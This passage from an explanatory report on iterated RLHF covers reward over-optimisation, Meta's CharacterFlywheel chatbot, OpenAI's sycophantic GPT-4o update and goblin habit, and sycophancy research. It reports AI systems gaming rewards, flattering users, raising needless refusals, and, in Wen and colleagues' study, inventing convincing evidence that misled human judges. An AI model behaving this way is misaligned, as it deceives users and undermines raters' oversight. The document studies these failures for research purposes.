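Suppose four reward models give one answer 1 point and a fifth, flawed model gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.5 points. The overrated answer scores higher on the mean, by 2 to 1.5. The second answer scores higher under the worst-case rule, by 1.5 to 1, and under the cautious rule with λ = 0.5, by 1.5 to 0.

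Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some tests, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and cautious rules removed over-optimisation. With PPO, both rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final true reward.

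The difference may arise because Wolf and colleagues' ensembles included older reward models, which had never been trained on the latest policy's answers and so could bring back errors that new comparisons had corrected. Larger reward models helped. With 160 million parameters, the average and worst-case rules came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round. However, ensembles can only catch errors that their members do not share. Coste and colleagues also tested them on policies that had not already over-optimised, so their results are evidence that ensembles can help prevent over-optimisation, but little evidence that they can reverse it.

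### Restart, continue or interpolate

The choice that matters most for a rescue is where the next round's policy starts. Bai and colleagues had restarted from the SFT model each time. Wolf and colleagues compared this with continuing from the last policy and with interpolation, which mixes the weights at the start and end of the previous round:

$$\theta_{k}^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

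With η = 1, each round continues from the last policy, and with η = 0, it restarts from the SFT model. With η = 0.5, the second round starts halfway between the SFT model and the first round's policy.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued training from one round to the next over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Their mean true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Runs that chose comparisons in the same way but restarted improved every time.

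Interpolation came between the two. Its average true reward rose steadily over the rounds but stayed below that of restarting. Interpolation also did not recover the seeds that had over-optimised badly. Those seeds matter to a developer who can do only one training run, because that run could fail even if the average over eight runs is good.

New feedback thus repaired the reward model more reliably than it repaired the policy. A few thousand comparisons were enough to guide a fresh policy well, while an over-optimised policy stayed stuck after a similar amount of labelling. The most successful version of the loop discards the over-optimised policy instead of rescuing it, and keeps only the comparisons. Each new policy therefore has to relearn everything useful that the last one had learned.

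The experiment does not completely separate the two repairs, because each run collected comparisons of its own policy's answers. The policies that continued may therefore also have had worse reward models. A cleaner test would train an over-optimised policy and a fresh one against the same reward model.

### Why an over-optimised policy is hard to retrain

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and is the average of −ln π(*y* | *x*) over the policy's own answers. A policy that chooses equally often between two answers, one padded and one concise, has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If training pushes the split to 99 to 1 in favour of the padded answer, entropy falls to 0.06 nats.

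Low entropy makes both steps of a rescue harder. If developers sample two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the evenly split policy produces about 500 pairs in which people can compare a padded answer with a concise one, while the narrowed policy produces about 20. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a reward model's errors become difficult to correct once the policy no longer produces diverse alternatives.

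Even a perfect reward model would then do little to correct the policy. When the narrowed policy answers a prompt 16 times, all 16 answers are padded 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning usually compares each answer's reward with the policy's typical reward, so a batch of equally padded answers gives almost no indication of what to change. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe training stalling in this way in *Scaling Up RL*. They found that sampling more randomly delayed the fall in entropy but didn't prevent it.

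Good answers can also become rare when the reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove this for a simple policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each answer. A training step changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. A common, fairly good answer can therefore gain faster than a rare, excellent one. In this invented example, the learning rate is 1:

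| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Good | 0.9 | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Bad | 0.0 | 20.0% | 16.2% |

The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the excellent answer becomes less likely. Huang and colleagues construct a case where the starting model needs no more than about six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. Training first makes that number enormous, and the policy then needs a similarly large number of steps to recover. Reward rises throughout, so a developer would see early progress followed by a long plateau. A KL penalty measured from the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy is too weak to protect the rare answers.

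This theorem suggests why correcting the reward may not be enough to rescue a policy that has already made its best answers rare. The theorem is not about over-optimisation, since its reward contains no errors.

### How far the result carries

Wolf and colleagues used one data set, small models and a simulated rater. This rater, the gold model, always gives the same pair of answers the same label, whereas human raters often disagree. People may also dislike an answer it scores highly. The team justified using a small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not change the shape of the over-optimisation curve, but that finding came from single rounds and did not cover recovery. Interpolation worked considerably better with the larger reward model, so recovery may become easier with scale.

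The weak KL penalty also makes the results harder to compare with ordinary practice. It was 2,000 times smaller than the one Coste and colleagues needed to stop a single reward model from being over-optimised in a similar setting. Policies trained with a stronger penalty should be less degraded at the end of a round. Gold scores also measure only part of recovery, since they do not show whether a policy has regained forgotten skills.

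Repairing the reward model can fail too. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that retraining on a policy's exploitative answers can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. Each answer receives a score from the current reward model and also affects the next one, but standard training ignores the effect on the next model. The danger is greatest when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

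In a small simulation, their policy first moved towards the best behaviour and then drifted away, even though they updated the reward model with the true scores of new samples after every round of policy training. The reward model learned from only 50 recent samples at a time. Giving the reward model more capacity could substantially improve the outcome. Wolf and colleagues likewise got better results with larger reward models and by keeping all past comparisons.

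Gauthier and colleagues propose correcting each answer's score for its expected effect on the next reward model. The simplest practical version uses the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models. A fall after retraining suggests that the earlier score was too high, so the answer loses points. They tested a version for paired comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It beat ordinary iterated RLHF in 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version with access to the simulated rater's preferences did better, winning 440 and losing 256. They trained only the last part of the reward model, which limited its capacity, so the experiment may exaggerate how often the problem would arise if the whole reward model were trained.

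The loop may also never converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that known convergence guarantees require small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO does not generally meet that condition, because a small change in reward can make a very different policy optimal.

### Continuing from a moved reference

Larger experiments show that continuing from the last policy can work when developers also update the reference model used to calculate the KL penalty. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies with up to 6.9 billion parameters in two or three stages. After each stage, they made the current policy the new reference, retrained the reward model and continued training.

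They collected no new comparisons. Instead, they gave more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy was likely to produce. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the original labels and judged the results. The table gives the share of summaries that it preferred to a reference summary:

| Policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
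| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

Moving the reference may explain much of the gain. The method flattens the new weights so heavily that even a million-fold difference in probability would change a comparison's weight by only about 1.4%. In a separate test with one random seed, moving the reference while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7% after three stages. Simply weakening the ordinary KL penalty helped less than the full method.

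These results conflict less with Wolf and colleagues' than they seem to. Ackermann and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.05, which is 500 times stronger than Wolf and colleagues', and even their policies from ordinary reinforcement learning beat the SFT models on summaries. Their experiments therefore show that a policy in reasonable condition can continue training, but do not test whether a collapsed one can be rescued. They did see a recovery in a toy task with two-dimensional actions, where true reward rose and then fell, but the policy came close to the optimum after they corrected the reward model. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), continually adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers made true reward rise faster, which also supports correcting the reward model during training.

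Huang and colleagues' theory explains how moving the reference can help. Developers can use a strong penalty at each stage, which protects the rare good answers, and still change the model a lot over many stages. The effects of the stages multiply, as they did in REBEL. This helps if the reward is correct but magnifies its errors otherwise, so developers who move the reference also need to keep improving the reward model. The theory's guarantee also depends on a good starting policy, because the number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of attempts that policy needs to produce a best answer. If developers moved the reference to a collapsed policy, the penalty would hold the model near the collapse.

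Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a different explanation. They found that resetting the reference led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly alter the proxy reward. They also found that the reward model was more accurate in these regions. At a sharp peak, the reward model often gives very different scores to similar answers, which people would be unlikely to do. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions instead of text, and it does not rule out a reward model that is wrong across a whole flat region.

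*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) provides further evidence from reasoning training. Removing both reference resets and the KL penalty substantially reduced performance, although the test does not show which mattered more.

Liu and colleagues came closer to a rescue. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a program could check. When they extended the first run, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. They replaced the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the model, cleared the training algorithm's stored statistics and resumed training, and validation scores improved again. If the snapshot came from before the drop, this was partly a return to a slightly earlier version of the model. Later the model began to repeat its answers without stopping.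 The researchers added a penalty for answers that did not end properly and continued training, which modestly shortened the answers.

Because programs checked the answers, these rewards were much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. To keep the policy's answers varied, the team also sampled 16 or 32 answers to each prompt with high randomness, and skipped prompts where the answers were all right or all wrong. Their policy therefore still produced both better and worse answers for training to distinguish, while Wolf and colleagues' over-optimised policies did so less and less.

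## What happens when feedback rounds run on real users?

The experiments on iterated RLHF described so far mostly used simulated raters and stopped after a few rounds. Companies with chat products have run similar training loops for longer, with real users supplying the conversations and some of the feedback. Meta improved a social chatbot this way over 15 generations, while OpenAI twice had to remove a behavior that its rewards had encouraged.

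### Fifteen generations of a social chatbot

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the models behind the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It produced 15 generations between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went to users. By Meta's account, a generation went through these steps:

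1. Meta gathered recent conversations from users and from its own testers.
2. Annotators compared answers, and the team retrained the reward models on all the comparisons so far.
3. The team sampled several answers to each recent prompt and kept the highest-scoring ones as examples for SFT. This is known as rejection sampling.
4. A short stage of DPO fixed urgent problems of safety and style.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the policy against the reward models, with a KL penalty.
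6. After offline tests, the team ran a week-long A/B test, which randomly assigned some users to the new model and others to the current one.

SFT started from Llama 3.1 rather than the previous generation, so the process resembles the restarting version of the loop, which worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Old habits can still pass to a new generation through the training data.

Meta tracked two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user engaged with the characters, and depth is the amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight deployed models raised engagement, according to Meta. That is true of each measure, but the exceptions differ. Version 8 had slightly lower breadth, within the margin of error, and version 12 had 2.9% lower depth. Six of the eight made a statistically clear gain on at least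 one measure. A new feature that let users ask for images raised breadth by about 1.7%, which accounted for nearly all of version 9's gain.

Unlike the earlier experiments, the project also provides evidence of the value of fresh human judgements. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted only 50–51% of annotators' choices in live chats from the next three batches, no better than guessing. Reward models retrained with each new batch predicted 63–67% of that batch's choices and did no worse than the old model on the September batch. Fresh prompts also helped in an A/B test, where reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions.

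### The generation that failed

Version 12 was over-optimised. Meta used two reward models, one trained on user conversations and the other on internal ones, and recorded how often each scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's.

| Version | Preferred by user reward model | Preferred by internal reward model | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
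| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Meta's team concluded that it had trained the policy towards answers that the user reward model scored unreliably. It set a rule that these preference rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Meta's figures support the rule only weakly, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded the limit on the user reward model and were among the most successful. The gap between the two reward models better distinguishes the failure from these successes, at 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Meta's two reward models were trained on different conversations, unlike those in Bai and colleagues' similar check, so they were less likely to share mistakes. However, one clear failure is not enough to establish how large a gap is dangerous.

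Stylistic habits also returned. The models overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and emoji use spiked around versions 11 and 12. The team suspected that the reward model favoured emojis, so they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team therefore had to clean the prompts too. A program that removed repetitive phrases from the SFT examples and training prompts cut the use of those phrases in live conversations by 60%.

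### Predicting what users will like

Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to an answer, for example whether they would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The team used these predictions only as extra scores for choosing SFT examples. It decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning because users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and rated the final answer instead, which would teach a model to write at length when it should ask. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common.

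A separate experiment at Meta did use such a prediction as a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji. About one answer in a thousand received one. The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier chat models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight given to hearts alongside helpfulness and safety.

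With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. That rise in hearts was barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Users often give a heart when they are saying goodbye, and the models learned to say goodbye more often. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish or "ok".

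An accurate prediction of user behaviour can therefore be a poor training target. The correlation of 0.95 came from models that nobody had trained to earn hearts, and training then produced answers for which hearts no longer matched quality. Han and colleagues limited the damage by choosing the smaller weight, but even that version wrote "bye" nearly three times as often as before.

### Did general ability survive, and does engagement measure alignment?

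Meta reports that instruction-following rose from 59.2% to 84.8% during CharacterFlywheel's development. The comparison with the ordinary Llama 3 model of the same size puts that rise in a different light:

| Test | Ordinary Llama 3 | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 59.2% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 72.3% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
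| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 35.4% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 63.4% | 77.4% | 76.2% |

The social chatbot caught up with the ordinary model in general knowledge and nearly caught up in following instructions. It remained behind in harder mathematics and on both programming tests. Between versions 2 and 14, it gained about 13 points on one programming test and lost about 9 on the other. Human feedback on chats can't fully explain the recoveries, because the team mixed Llama 3.1's general training data into SFT and DPO to protect these scores. Version 2 also dates from March 2024, four months before Meta released Llama 3.1, so it may have had a weaker starting model.

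Some of the team's measurements do bear on alignment. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, although on a broader set of prompts it was still about 16% by version 15. Needless refusals on internal conversations jumped from 17% to 29% in version 5, then fell to about 15% by version 15. In these cases, the team corrected the model's mistakes in later rounds because it was measuring them.

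People may talk to a character more because it is helpful or funny, but also because it flatters them or because they are lonely. Measures of engagement breadth and depth don't distinguish between these reasons. The A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because over-optimising the reward model had stopped raising engagement. A model that raised engagement in ways that harmed its users would pass the same test.

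### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly as a reward. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

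OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company tests many small changes to its chat models separately, then combines them in one new model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including the new reward from users' ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

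Offline tests of the update looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings, and the update had been trained on those same ratings. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because the test results were favourable.

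OpenAI reversed the decision within days. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did not repair the sycophantic model with further rounds of feedback. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

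### Where the goblins came from

The second OpenAI case was almost harmless. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include creature words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

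Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the source. One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

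That reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit also spread to answers without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI describes a loop that can spread and reinforce such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model produces during training.
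4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The next round of training makes the word more common still.

The fourth step limits how much restarting each round from the SFT model can help. If the SFT examples include answers from an over-optimised policy, restarting can bring back that policy's unwanted behaviours. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with an unexplained abundance of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

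OpenAI had to fix both the reward and the training data. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of the data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

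A slight increase in agreement or false confidence could spread through reused answers in the same way as the word "goblin", which is easy to search for, but searching for odd words would not reveal it.

### Raters who prefer agreement

In the goblin case, people disliked the habit once they saw enough of it. Sycophancy is harder to correct with human feedback because many people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that did not. People rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to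 repair the relationship. Retraining on these ratings would have favored the sycophantic version, even though it gave worse advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in actual use. The study used automated classifiers to look for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

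The timing of ratings may explain part of this. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appears cannot reflect that regret. Other users acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed and mostly went on believing them, so a later rating might not have helped. Sharma and colleagues also tested a different source of judgement, a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it still sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

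How much does training magnify such a preference? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let *p* be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) over the agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

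$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher than every correction. With β = 0.05, agreement rises to 76%. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the same bias raises agreement to about 7%. The bias is therefore most dangerous on questions where the reference model is uncertain, and less so where it already corrects the user almost every time.

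Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons without the reward model scoring agreement higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average difference in reward equals the average log odds of the raters' preferences, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against nine corrections but only 1% of the time against a tenth, the average is slightly below zero, and the learned reward favours correction, at least under light training. With a weak KL penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse this.

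To find out how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues told a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. Public reward models, which learn from human feedback, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Optimising for reward by picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The proportion might differ for answers the model would give without instructions to agree or correct.

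The researchers also suspect that the bias towards agreement is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the false belief themselves. Thumbs ratings always come from the user who wrote the prompt, while hired annotators usually judge other people's prompts. The researchers have not tested this, but if they are right, a company that replaces annotators with users gets more feedback but also a stronger bias.

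### Errors that raters cannot see

A rater who doesn't want flattery can still approve a wrong answer because the mistake is hard to find. In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, both with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. One reward model for this task was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general comparisons of chatbots. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

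The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers in three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. Judges earned more for being right. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often:

| Task and reward | Approval, change in points | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
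| Reading, reward from general comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first reading experiment, the judges were less accurate than random guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges checking programs spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before, so the judges had not become careless.

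Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The policy could therefore rarely learn the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, could only score how plausible an argument sounded. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

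Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original decline. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two experiments, so they have not shown that people would not be misled by the corrected models.

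The finding that the original judges approved more wrong answers still stands, but it is best read as evidence about training in which the reward does not distinguish correct answers from persuasive ones. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, which supports this reading. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often the reward fails in this way in ordinary RLHF. This failure is most likely on long or specialised tasks, where raters have no time to check the facts and the reward model learns from their guesses.

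More rounds of the same feedback would not help with either problem, just as they would not have stopped the copying that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded.

### Better reviewers, tests and signals

These faults may lie in particular feedback systems, and developers could fix them without giving up on human judgement. The cases partly support this view. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before the launch, and the company could have waited while they worked out what. Expert review is less reliable when the change is small, as with the first goblins, or when even experts find the answers hard to check.

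Targeted tests can measure a suspected habit. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing scores for answers to the same task with and without the suspect words. Meta routinely checks whether features such as length and emojis are more common in the answers that its annotators or reward models prefer. Developers could adapt the measurements by Shapira and colleagues into a similar check for sycophancy and run it on a reward model before training a policy against it. All of these tests require someone to identify the habit first. An automatic detector worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' models.

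Developers can also give raters and reward models the information needed to judge an answer, as the corrected reading experiment did, and use thumbs ratings to select examples instead of as a direct reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, which should discourage needless goodbyes.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing answer:

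$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the earlier example, λ is 0.1, which exactly cancels the agreeing answers' advantage and keeps agreement at its pre-training level of 30% but does not lower it. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers proved that the correction is minimal but did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers. It is still unknown how much such a penalty would reduce helpfulness in a full training run.

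## How is a model trained against several objectives at once, and where do they conflict?

The sycophancy penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose trains a model both to please raters and to avoid endorsing false beliefs. Multi-objective retraining extends this to anything developers can score, such as accuracy, safety, length or closeness to an earlier model. Each added objective is meant to protect something that training on the main one might damage. Whether it does depends on how developers combine the scores and whether one model can do well on all of them.

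### Adding rewards together

The simplest method gives each reward a weight and adds them up:

$$r(x,y)\;=\;\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

Training then treats the total as a single reward. Suppose a model can give a candid answer, which scores 1.0 on quality and 0.2 on user approval, or a flattering one, which scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of *w*, the candid answer totals 1 + 0.2*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9*w*. The flattering answer has the higher total when *w* is above 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

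Near that point, a small change in the weight can change the policy sharply. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty is β = 0.01, raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.65 increases the share of flattering answers from under 1% to over 99%. With β = 0.05, the same increase in *w* raises the share from 27% to 75%. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update describes a shift of this kind, in which several changes together weakened the main reward.

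The effect of the weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If approval were scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the flattering answer would win at a weight of 0.0057.

### Answers that no weights select

Suppose the model can also give a tactful answer that scores 0.75 on quality and 0.55 on approval. Neither of the other answers beats it on both scores, so it lies on the Pareto front. But its weighted sum is higher than the candid answer's only if *w* is above 0.71, and higher than the flattering answer's only if *w* is below 0.43, so no weight makes it the top-scoring answer.

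On a graph of quality against approval, the tactful answer lies below the straight line between the other two, so the front curves inwards there. Whatever the weights, one of the other two answers has a higher weighted sum, so maximising that sum never selects the tactful answer.

Tchebycheff scalarisation avoids this by minimising the worst shortfall from the best achievable scores:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\lambda_i\,\big(v_i^{*}-v_i(\pi)\big)$$

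Here *v*ᵢ(π) is the policy's average score on objective *i*, *v*ᵢ* is the best score any policy achieves on it, and λᵢ is its weight. With both weights set to 1, the worst shortfall is 0.7 for the candid answer, 0.4 for the flattering answer and 0.35 for the tactful answer, so the tactful answer wins.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front only when a policy must always give the same answer to a prompt. They don't when the policy may choose at random, as language models usually do, because it can then reach averages of different answers' scores. For example, a policy that gives the flattering answer 60% of the time and the candid one 40% averages 0.76 on quality and 0.62 on approval, which beats the tactful answer on both.

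That may not be what the developers want, since most users of this policy would still get flattery. Applying the Tchebycheff formula to the policy's averages doesn't solve this, because the mixture has smaller shortfalls too. Developers who want every answer to be reasonably good have to score each answer by its own worst shortfall before averaging.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights are inadequate for language models because they provably miss these inward-curving regions. Qiu and colleagues' result weakens that argument but does not settle the matter, because their proof covers policies that can take on any set of probabilities, and training a neural network may not find the best policy.

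*Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimises the software around a model, points out that the shape of the front matters only when objectives trade off. In one of its tests, the final front contained a single program that was best on both objectives. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that, in a small reinforcement-learning benchmark, the Tchebycheff method reached several solutions in the dent but still left gaps in the front after 11 different weightings.

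### Limits instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore replaced the fixed weight with a limit. Their annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model *R* on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model *C* on the harmlessness data, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. The policy then had to solve

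$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C]+d\;\le\;0$$

where 𝔼 means the average over the policy's answers and a larger *d* makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on *R* − λ*C*, then adjusts the multiplier λ, which in a simple version follows

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\!\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta J_C\big)$$

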